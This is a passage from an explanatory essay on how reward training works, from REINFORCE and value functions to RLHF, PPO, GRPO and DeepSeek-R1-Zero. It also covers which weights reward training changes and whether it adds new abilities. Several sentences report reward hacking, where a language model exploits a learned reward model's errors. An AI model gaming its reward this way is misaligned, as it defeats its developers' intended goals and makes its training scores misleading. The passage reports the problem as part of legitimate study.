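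Tajwar and colleagues propose a small change to REINFORCE as a remedy. They divide the summed gradients by the number of successful draws instead of the total number of draws. For the one-logit example at p = 0.01, with 100 draws per step, this raises the average push from 0.0099 to 0.63. On ImageNet, with 1,024 or more guesses per image, the method came close to cross-entropy. But it can't learn from an input if every draw fails. For a maze-solving experiment, the researchers began with a short stage of supervised training so that the network would sometimes succeed.

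Information theory also shows this limit, which Turing had already noticed when he wrote about teaching by reward. A supplied answer carries more information the less the learner expected it. If the learner gave the right answer a probability of 0.01, being told that answer supplies 6.6 bits, while being told only whether its own attempt succeeded supplies 0.08 bits on average. A report of success or failure supplies at most one bit, when the two are equally likely. On long tasks, the learner generates many tokens for each such report. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks on which OpenAI's model o3 succeeds half the time, and guesses that one attempt takes a million generated tokens. A pass-or-fail reward would then supply less than one bit per million tokens.

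Reward often works quickly on language models, even though that calculation seems to imply that it should hardly work. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) says that strong gains can appear in as few as ten training steps. Its explanation, which it labels speculative, is that the few bits that reward provides all concern success at the task, while most of what a model learns from next-word prediction is irrelevant to it. The post does not measure this. It accepts that the method needs a model that already succeeds at a workable rate, and that reward could not teach a model language from scratch.

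### Which of many actions earned the reward

A game of Go or a long written answer involves many actions but often only one reward, at the end. The simplest extension of REINFORCE multiplies the log-probability gradient of every action in the sequence by the same advantage and adds up the results.

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(r - b) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial \ln \pi(a_t)}{\partial w}$$

Every move the network made becomes more likely after a win and less likely after a loss, whether or not the move was good. Working out which actions deserve credit for the result is called the credit assignment problem.

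In a sequence of 100 yes-or-no choices, the first 99 might be coin flips that don't affect the reward. The last choice is the small network's, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of 0.6. When one such sequence succeeds, each useless choice gets a push of 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, which is slightly more than the 0.161 that the useful choice gets.

Averaging over many sequences separates the useful choice from the useless ones. A useless choice turns up as often in failures as in successes, so its pushes average to zero, while the last choice gets an average push of 0.240. But in a single sequence, the random pushes on the 99 useless choices have a combined size of about 2.4, ten times the useful push. It takes about 100 sequences to bring the average of these random pushes down to the size of the useful one, and more to make it small. Williams reported that REINFORCE was generally very slow even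 when it succeeded, and especially slow on sequences, because it spreads credit or blame uniformly over all past times.

If rewards arrive during the sequence, the program multiplies each action's gradient only by the rewards that follow, because an action can't affect a reward that came before it. This improves learning and has no drawback.

A value function goes further. It estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation. Write V(s) for the value of situation s. When an action leads from s to a new situation s' and brings a reward r, the temporal-difference error is

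$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. The error is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. In the next table, a player wins a four-move game worth 1 point, γ is 1, and the value after each move takes the opponent's reply into account.

| Move | Value before | Value after | Temporal-difference error | Advantage with a single baseline of 0.5 |
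|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | -0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 (win) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

REINFORCE with a single baseline reinforces all four moves equally. The temporal-difference errors show that the second move was a mistake, even though the player won. The errors add up to 0.5, the final reward minus the value at the start, so they divide that difference among the moves.

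The program also has to learn the values from experience. After each move, it shifts its estimate of the previous situation's value a little towards the reward plus the discounted value of the new situation.

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

With a step size α of 0.1, the value of the position before the second move drops from 0.7 to 0.67. Over many games, information about wins and losses spreads backwards from final positions to earlier ones. When there are too many situations for a table, a neural network estimates the values, and backpropagation adjusts its weights to move the estimates towards the same targets.

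Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, together with a value function, the critic, and use the critic's error in place of the advantage. This reduces noise because an action no longer gets credit or blame for everything that happened later. But it also introduces bias, because if the critic's estimate for a position is too high, training reinforces the moves that lead to it. Many programs compromise by adding up the actual rewards for several steps and using the critic's estimate for the rest. Other methods, such as Q-learning, learn a value for each action in each situation and mostly choose the action with the highest value, so they don't need a separate policy.

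Value functions are standard in game-playing and robotics. Trainers have also tried them on language models but found that simpler policy gradients work better, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*.

### Trying actions that look worse

A policy gets no reward information about actions it never draws. If it settles early on an action worth 0.5, it may never try another worth 1. Choosing the action that has worked best so far is exploitation, and trying others to learn about them is exploration. Supervised learning has no such trade-off, because the training examples don't depend on what the network does.

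A policy-gradient method explores by choosing actions at random according to their probabilities, and training gradually removes that randomness. As one action's probability approaches 1, the policy stops sampling the others. Williams discussed a simple two-action version of the rule that is certain to settle on one action. On average it moves towards the better action, but it has some chance of settling on the worse one. He compared it to a random walk between two barriers, where a run of steps in the wrong direction can end the walk.

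A common remedy is to add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities. For the small network, with z for the logit and β for the size of the bonus, the average push becomes

$$p(1-p)(1 - \beta z)$$

Without the entropy bonus, the push stays positive however large the logit gets. With β = 0.5, it reaches zero at a logit of 2, where "yes" has a probability of 0.88. The policy then keeps trying "no" 12% of the time and loses 12% of the reward as a result. Williams mentions experiments in which an entropy term helped some networks search especially well.

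He also described a policy that adjusts how widely it searches. It draws a number from a bell curve, and training changes the curve's centre and width. The curve narrows when a number close to the centre earns more than the recent average, and widens when a number far from the centre does. The search therefore narrows once the centre reaches the top of a broad hill of reward, though there may be a higher hill elsewhere.

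Tajwar and colleagues survey many other methods, including random noise in the weights and bonuses for visiting unfamiliar situations. None guarantees that a policy will find a long, unlikely sequence of correct actions. Language models partly avoid the problem because pretraining already makes many sensible actions fairly likely. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* calls exploration in general "still strikingly far from solved".

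### Learning from reward without backpropagation

REINFORCE uses backpropagation to find out how each weight affected the log-probability of the chosen action. Two families of methods do without this.

Random weight perturbation changes every weight by a small random amount, runs the network again and checks whether the result improved. If it did, the weights move further in the direction of the change. If it got worse, they move the other way. With ε for the list of random changes and σ for their size, the update is

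$$\Delta w = \eta\,\frac{J(w + \sigma\varepsilon) - J(w)}{\sigma}\,\varepsilon$$

The method needs only forward passes, one number for the change in reward, and a record of how each weight was altered. It works even if the network contains jumps that break backpropagation. When the changes to the weights are small, the average update follows the gradient.

A single trial, though, is a poor guide to how most weights should change. Suppose that a trial on the small network raises A's output weight, A's weight on the first input and B's weight on the first input by 0.01, and lowers the other three weights by 0.01. The logit rises from 0.400 to 0.403 because the three helpful changes slightly outweigh the three harmful ones, so the method keeps going in that direction. One of the harmful changes lowers A's weight on the second input, the weight that most needed to go up.

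The problem grows with the size of the network. In a network with n weights, the squared length of a single update averages about n times that of the true gradient, and almost all the excess is noise. Matching the accuracy of one backward pass therefore takes a number of trials roughly proportional to the number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, this saves few trials compared with nudging the weights one at a time. If the reward comes from random draws, its noise can also hide a change as small as 0.003 in the logit.

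There are exceptions. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used a version of this method, which is easy to spread over many processors, to train networks to play Atari games and to walk in a simulator. In 2023 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues used forward passes alone to adapt pretrained language models with tens of billions of weights. They argued that the size of the network matters less after pretraining because the loss is then sensitive to changes in relatively few directions.

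Reward-modulated Hebbian rules add reward as a third factor to Hebb's idea that a connection strengthens when the two neurons it links are active together. Each connection keeps a fading trace of recent joint activity, and a reward signal sent to the whole network turns these traces into lasting changes in the connections' weights.

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(r - b) \times \text{trace of joint activity}$$

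Such rules change each connection using only the activity at its two ends and the shared signal, so brains could plausibly use them. However, the simplest version doesn't follow the gradient. After a rewarded "yes" with a baseline of 0.6, it would raise B's weight on the second input from 0.5 to 0.540, because B and that input were both active. REINFORCE with the same baseline would lower the weight to 0.487, because B's activity made "yes" less likely.

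The rule becomes more accurate if each neuron behaves somewhat randomly and the trace records how far its activity departed from what was expected. Williams showed that in a network made entirely of random on-off neurons, the following change follows the gradient of expected reward on average:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(r - b)\,(y_i - p_i)\,x_j$$

Here p_i is neuron i's probability of switching on, y_i is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't, and x_j is the input on the connection. Every neuron receives the same reward and learns from the correlation between its own variations and the reward. As Williams pointed out, the rule ignores everything about how the neurons connect to one another. Backpropagation uses those connections to work out each neuron's effect. Without them, each neuron has to discover its effect by trial and error amid the random variations of all the others, and this noise increases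 with the number of neurons.

Experiments on animals suggest that brains use a reward signal of roughly this kind. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. These cells release the chemical dopamine over large areas of the brain. An unexpected drop produced a burst of firing. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue such as a light came before the juice, the burst followed the cue, and the juice produced little response. When the experimenters withheld expected juice, firing dropped below its usual rate at the time it was due.

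In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that a temporal-difference error has the same pattern. It is positive when a light unexpectedly raises the value of the situation, zero when a predicted reward arrives, and negative when the reward doesn't arrive. In 2014 Sho Yagishita and colleagues reported evidence for the trace as well. They found that dopamine enlarged recently active synapses in mouse brain tissue only if it arrived within about two seconds of the activity.

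This evidence supports the idea that reward helps change synapses, but it does not explain credit assignment. A signal that reaches many synapses at once can indicate that things went better than expected without indicating which synapses helped. Dopamine neurons also respond to novelty and movement, and neuroscientists still disagree about how much of their activity the temporal-difference error explains. In their 2020 review of backpropagation and the brain, Lillicrap and colleagues proposed that feedback connections might give neurons more specific information about their errors, but it is unknown whether brains do this.

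Engineers have less reason to accept these restrictions. Learning rules designed to suit biology often work on small networks and fail on large ones. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, written by someone who worked on such rules for years, suggests that most of them probably optimize slightly the wrong quantity. This error does little harm in a small network but more in a large one, where more data can average out noise but can't remove a consistent error.

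Learning from reward can also use backpropagation. Williams showed that a network can have randomness only at its output, where it is needed for exploration, and ordinary neurons everywhere else. Backpropagation computes exactly how every weight affected the log-probability of the chosen action, so the only noise left in the weight updates comes from the random choice of action and from the reward. Policy-gradient training of language models uses this arrangement, with each token drawn at random from the model's output probabilities.

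## How language models are trained by reward, and what that alters inside them

After pretraining, a language model continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer, but it may also write three more questions, because its training text includes lists of questions. Developers therefore train it further, usually first on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then with reward. In reward training, the model writes an answer one randomly sampled token at a time, the answer is scored, and a policy gradient adjusts the weights. Reward-based methods differ mainly in where the score comes from and how they keep the updates stable.

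### Scores learned from people's preferences

Most people can pick the better of two answers, but few could score thousands of them on a consistent scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people therefore compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score each answer. The difference between two scores is converted into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer, using the same formula that the small network applied to its logit.

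$$P(\text{people prefer } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.7, it predicts a probability of 0.690 that a person will prefer A. If the person does prefer A, the output error is 0.690 - 1 = -0.310, and the update raises A's score and lowers B's. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the person's choice as the right answer. Afterwards the language model writes new answers, and the reward model scores them without anyone reading them. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 this way. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original model with 175 billion.

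A machine can also make the comparisons. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built a reward model for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They also made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long ones. A separate reward model for safety learned from answers to 106,000 prompts, each answer labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

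A reward model only estimates what people want, and a language model can learn to exploit errors in those estimates, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek's researchers used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of their final training stage, because they found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking.

### Limiting how far the model moves

Generating answers is slow, so trainers often make several updates from one batch of them. After the first update, the answers come from a slightly outdated policy, and a few lucky samples could push the weights too far. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2017, reduces this risk. For each token it computes ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model drew it. With A for the advantage, training maximizes

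$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and ε is 0.2. If its advantage is positive, the token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability passes 0.12. If the advantage is negative, it stops below 0.08. Taking the minimum leaves the gradient in place when the probability has moved the wrong way, so clipping never blocks a correction.

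The second safeguard is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For an answer to which the reference gives probability π_ref and the current model gives π, DeepSeek's version is

$$D = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1$$

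The penalty is zero when the current model and the reference give the answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. It is 0.193 if the current model makes the answer twice as likely as the reference does. A coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. DeepSeek's researchers set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so their penalty restrained how fast the model drifted more than how far it drifted in total.

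### Answers that a program can check

For mathematics and code, a program can often check whether an answer is right by comparing the final number with the known solution or running the code on test cases. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* contrasts these problems with human preferences, which are subjective. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as one reason reinforcement learning became central to "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long working before they answer.

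PPO normally estimates the advantage with a value network, which can be as large as the language model itself. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the de facto algorithm for verifiable rewards, removes the value network. It samples a group of G answers to the same question and compares them with one another. The advantage of answer i is

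$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. GRPO then maximizes PPO's clipped expression, minus the KL penalty, averaged over the group.

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big]$$

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, and two of eight sampled answers end in 408, which is correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets -0.25/0.433 = -0.58. The update makes every token of the two correct answers more likely and every token of the six wrong ones less likely, regardless of what each token contributed to the result.

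| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | -0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | -0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | -1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | -2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all eight answers succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

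Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the signal from hard questions. With large groups, it changes the average push in the one-logit example from p(1 - p) to its square root. At p = 0.01, this raises the push from 0.0099 to about 0.1, which is still only a tenth of the supervised push. With small groups, the harder problem is getting any correct answers at all. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, a group of eight has only a 7.7% chance of containing a correct answer, and a group of 16 only 14.9%.

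### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Most reasoning models go through several kinds of training, which makes it hard to tell what reward contributed. It is easier to tell with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because Guo and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning and started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights. A fixed prompt told the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second, in marked sections. Two equally weighted rewards depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the output followed the format. Neither depended on the quality of the reasoning. The researchers avoided learned reward models for this training because they had found such models vulnerable to reward hacking in large runs.

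Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers. Training ran for 10,400 steps, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. At first, an answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and the researchers doubled this limit after step 8,200.

The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Both final figures were well above the average human competitor's score. The answers also grew longer during training, as the model checked earlier steps and tried alternative methods more often. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in passages where the model re-examined its work. The reward did not directly depend on length or checking, but answers with these properties were presumably correct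 more often, so training made them more likely. Accuracy and length both jumped when the researchers raised the length limit, so part of the gain depended on allowing longer answers.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, because rewarding the final answer does nothing to make the reasoning legible. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added supervised fine-tuning, preference rewards and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance. R1 scored 79.8% on the mathematics contest, barely more than R1-Zero. But on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, R1 scored 87.6% and R1-Zero scored 24.7%. The gain in mathematics came mostly from correctness rewards, while the later stages mainly changed how the model answers ordinary requests.

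### Which weights change

Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour a lot while leaving most of its weights almost unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models from before and after this training and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. A weight counted as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001.

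| Model after training | Method | Trained on its own fresh answers | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | yes | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | yes | 68.5% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | yes | 80.8% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | yes | 77.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | no | 81.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | no | 95.2% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | no | 96.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | KTO | no | 81.2% |
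| Llama 3 8B Instruct | SimPO | no | 86.5% |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO | no | 76.9% |

The last four methods in the table learn from a fixed collection of good and bad answers, without sampling new ones. Mukherjee and colleagues count these methods as reinforcement learning, though they don't involve trial and error. In the models the team examined, supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

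The changed weights were spread over nearly all layers and all types of component, except for the layer-normalization weights, which only rescale activations and hardly changed. The changes were also nearly full-rank. The changes to a layer's weights form a grid, or matrix, whose rank is low if a few shared patterns can be combined to produce every row. In the four models tested, the average rank was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. Someone looking for the effect of reward therefore can't examine just one layer, or a few patterns per layer.

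High rank doesn't prove that the model needed so many independent changes, though, because scattered small changes give a matrix high rank even if most of them have little effect. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report which found that reinforcement learning can match full training even when the change to each matrix is limited to a single pattern (rank 1).

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training only the weights that change would be enough. They trained a model fully and recorded which weights had changed. Then they repeated the training from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but updated only those weights. They did this with DPO, which learns from preferred and rejected answers, and with PRIME, which scores steps as well as final answers. The restricted models performed at least as well as the fully trained ones, with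 average scores of 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME. Updating the remaining weights was therefore not needed for the gain. But the researchers could identify which weights to update only by doing the full training first.

They also claim that the restricted training produces nearly the same model, but their evidence for this is weaker. With DPO, 94.0% of all weights matched between the two models, and with PRIME 90.5% did. Weights outside the subnetwork match automatically, because neither run changed them. PRIME's subnetwork contains only 20% to 23% of the weights, so the 9.5% that differ make up between 40% and 50% of the subnetwork. All the weights match within a tolerance of 0.0001, but that is a loose test, because at a typical learning rate of one millionth a weight needs about 100 steps in the same direction to move that far.

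The researchers then looked for the cause of the sparsity. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping (a limit on the size of each update) from a GRPO run only lowered the share of unchanged weights from 69.8% to 68.8%. The source of the training text mattered much more. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own output left only 6.8% to 7.7%. So sparse changes seem to come less from reward than from training on text the model was already likely to write. This fits the fact that the output error is small for a token that already has a high probability.

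### How much of the sparsity is rounding

Language models usually store their weights in a format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring representable values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change smaller than about 0.00006 disappears when the program rounds the weight. At a learning rate of one millionth, a weight needs about 60 steps in the same direction to move that far. Many training programs keep a more precise master copy of the weights, in which small changes accumulate, but the model that writes the answers uses the rounded copy. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that in a model with 1.7 billion weights, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the rounded weights changed per step, and that the rounded copy lagged the master copy by 50 to 150 steps.

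Zhu and colleagues argue that Mukherjee and colleagues' fixed tolerance of 0.00001 is unreliable, because the spacing between representable values depends on the size of the weight. A weight near 0.0005 can move by two representable values and still count as unchanged. Using a test that detects any change in the stored value, they found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning between 0.6% and 18.8%. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights, but its range starts much lower than the one Mukherjee and colleagues reported. The lowest figures, 36.3% and 38.4%, come from a 1.5-billion-weight model that Nvidia researchers trained for more than 3,000 steps on varied tasks. Three other reinforcement-learning runs from the same starting model left 45.5% to 53.8% unchanged.

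Zhu and colleagues then raised the learning rate, and most of the apparent sparsity vanished. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found the same when they stored weights in a more precise format, although this did not improve the model's performance. These results are evidence against Mukherjee and colleagues' view that most of the unchanged weights received no gradient. Training probably produces updates for nearly all the weights, but most are too small to change the stored values. The sparsity is real in the file that people download and run, but it doesn't show that training ignored the unchanged weights.

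Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding isn't the whole explanation, because the visible changes recur in the same places. They compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In one block of the network, about 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues had also found more overlap than expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues propose that the pretrained weights direct the updates away from each matrix's principal directions, along which it amplifies its input most. Performance dropped markedly when they let only the weights most involved in those directions change, but training closely followed the unrestricted run when they let only small weights outside those directions change.

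The overlap doesn't show how much of it comes from steering and how much from rounding. All five runs began with the same weights, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) points out that a large weight needs a larger update before its stored value changes. Rounding would therefore hide changes to the same large weights in every run, which would produce some overlap even without steering. When Zhu and colleagues rotated the network's internal coordinates without changing its outputs, the overlap disappeared, as their theory predicts. But a rotation also changes which weights are large, so overlap caused by rounding would mostly disappear too.

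### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers still dispute whether reward teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it succeed more often on problems it could already solve. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model, which has only been pretrained, solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%, and reinforcement learning changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 6% to 45%. With 100 attempts, the base model almost always solves A and solves B 87% of the time, for an average of 93%, while the trained model can't get above 50% because it never solves B.

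In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, code and problems with images. They tested models with 7 to 32 billion weights, among others. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models caught up and overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a 32-billion-weight base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results.

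A model can reach the right number by luck if it has hundreds of attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it answered correctly. The results showed the same pattern in programming, where luck rarely gets code past every test. For two problems, the researchers also checked how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers, and found them among its more probable outputs. By contrast, a model that learned by imitating a stronger model's longer solutions did better than its base at every number of attempts tested. Imitation supplies text that the base model would rarely write, while reward can act only on what the model samples.

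One would also expect GRPO with small groups to reduce coverage. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites research that attributes this loss to hard questions whose rare successes never appear in the sample, and to a winner-take-all effect in which training reinforces the answers the model already favours.

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that they tested models after too little training on too narrow a range of tasks. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia made this case in 2025 with ProRL, the long training run on varied tasks that left the fewest weights unchanged in Zhu and colleagues' comparison. Liu and colleagues reported that the trained model solved some problems on which its starting model failed at every attempt, and that the gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake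 its base model.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that reward could produce new abilities by making a model more reliable at small steps it can already do. The model can then complete chains of these steps that the base model would practically never complete. For example, if a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, it succeeds about 12% of the time. Whether training has improved existing abilities or added a new one therefore depends on whether we look at individual steps or whole problems. It also depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. A language model gives every string of tokens some probability, so, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, an astronomically large number of attempts would find any solution.

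The starting model limits what training by reward can achieve. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which reward worked best on problems that the model had not yet mastered but that were not impossible for it. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that training can get stuck in a poor solution, even on a very simple task, if the base model is bad enough. Faulty reasoning earns reward when it reaches the right answer, so training may reinforce it instead of the correct reasoning.

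Other evidence from 2026 mostly supports the view that reward redirects abilities the model already has. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments in which a base model generated the text, but researchers substituted the trained model's choice of token at a few uncertain points. This recovered most of the trained model's accuracy. In another experiment it cites, starting the base model's answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain. These results suggest that the base model could already do most of the work but rarely began in the right way. *What Outcome RL Buys* adds that researchers have reproduced much of the gain with different sampling methods, and even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

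*What Broke & Why* (2026) goes further than its data when it states without qualification that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. In its example, 200 training steps raised a 14-billion-weight model's single-attempt success rate by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, fell from 0.667 to 0.633. On a test with 30 problems, that drop would be a single problem, from 20 solved to 19.

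*What Outcome RL Buys* describes all the earlier evidence as observational, because nobody had given a model the content it lacked and tested whether the model could then learn it through reward training. The evidence that reward mostly improves reliability is fairly strong for short training runs on small and medium-sized open models. It is weaker for the longest runs at the largest companies, because outsiders rarely have the starting model to compare. Guo and colleagues, whose R1-Zero showed one of the largest gains, concluded that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning.

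### How little information a reward carries

A reward carries far less information than a page of text. Suppose a page has 650 tokens and the model gave each one a probability of a quarter before seeing it. Each token then supplies 2 bits, for a total of 1,300. If the model answers a question correctly a quarter of the time, a right-or-wrong reward for that question supplies 0.81 bits on average, so the page carries as much information as about 1,600 rewards.

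R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers could therefore supply at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, about as much information as 4,100 such pages contain. The format reward could at most double this. The base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*. That is about 23 billion pages of the same length.

The comparison overstates the advantage of text for any particular task, because much of a page is irrelevant to the task, while a reward is always relevant. The model's own answers contain far more bits than the rewards do, but *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) points out that most of those bits are noise, because they come from random sampling, which adds no information about the task.

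Mukherjee and colleagues found that 14% of R1-Zero's weights changed, or about 94 billion. That is nearly 18,000 changed weights for every bit of information about correctness, so each change can't record a separate lesson from the rewards. Most of the detail in the changes must come from elsewhere, such as the pretrained weights through which the gradient passed, the answers the model happened to draw, and rounding. Listing or counting the changed weights is therefore a poor way to find out what the model learned or how much.

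The useful part of what reward training changes in a language model might have a short description, such as "check the result before answering". That description still depends on whatever the pretrained network already does when it checks a result. Researchers can compare neuron activity before and after reward training, but to explain a difference they also need to understand the computations the pretrained network already performed.

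## How learned computations differ from programs written by hand

Researchers have worked out in detail how a few trained networks perform their tasks, so we can compare them with ordinary programs for the same tasks. Addition is a good first example because most readers know a correct method for it.

### Addition as rotation

In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. So 100 + 20 gives 7. A programmer might write it like this:

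```
def add_mod_113(a, b):
    total = a + b
    if total >= 113:
        total = total - 113
    return total
```

Anyone who reads Python can confirm that the function is right for every pair of numbers without running it.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do the same job and then worked out its method from the weights. The network has a single layer with four attention components and 512 neurons, a residual stream that holds 128 numbers per token, and more than 200,000 weights in total. Each number from 0 to 112 is a separate token, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

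The trained network gets almost every pair right by turning each number into an angle, with no step that subtracts 113. At frequency k, the number a gets the angle w_k a, where w_k is 2πk/113. Counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle once at frequency 1 and 14 times at frequency 14. Adding the angles for a and b gives the angle for a + b, and a sum of 113 lands at the same point on the circle as 0, so the count starts again without a subtraction.

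The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which it gets from the weights that turn tokens into lists of numbers. The attention components and neurons then combine the two inputs according to two identities from school trigonometry. With θ_a for the angle of a and θ_b for the angle of b, they are

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \sin\theta_a \cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

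The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer c, whose angle is θ_c, using a third identity.

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c) = \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b)\cos\theta_c + \sin(\theta_a + \theta_b)\sin\theta_c$$

This cosine is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. The logit for c is roughly the sum of these cosines over several frequencies.

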